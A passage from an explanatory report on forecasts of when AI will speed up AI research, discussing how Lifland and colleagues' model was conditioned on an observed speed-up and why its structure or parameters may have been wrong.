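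| Self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. Each depends on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figures, or both, so an error in either would shift the dates in several rows. Each also assumes that a recent trend or the existing model will hold.

The forecast in the top row needs particular care because it relies on the model's structure just after the model did badly. Lifland and colleagues kept the model's parameter distributions and selected the runs that had produced the observed speed-up. Such runs were rare, so they come from an extreme part of the distribution. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted arrival became later, because runs that match only the November figure usually accelerate faster than that over the summer.

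The group examined whether the forecast missed because the model had the wrong parameters or the wrong structure, but it calls its analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of its leading explanations is that AI systems that nearly automate coding may already save researchers a lot of time. A model that ties most of the benefit to full automation would then predict the speed-up too late.

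The relation between AI's capability and its contribution to research may also have changed. Lifland and colleagues infer that each extra ECI point has recently multiplied AI's contribution to software research by more than earlier points did. If the forecasting model only had the wrong value for this effect, a wider distribution over the value would have made the speed-up less surprising. But if the effect grows as AI systems improve, a forecasting model that treats it as constant needs an equation that lets it vary.
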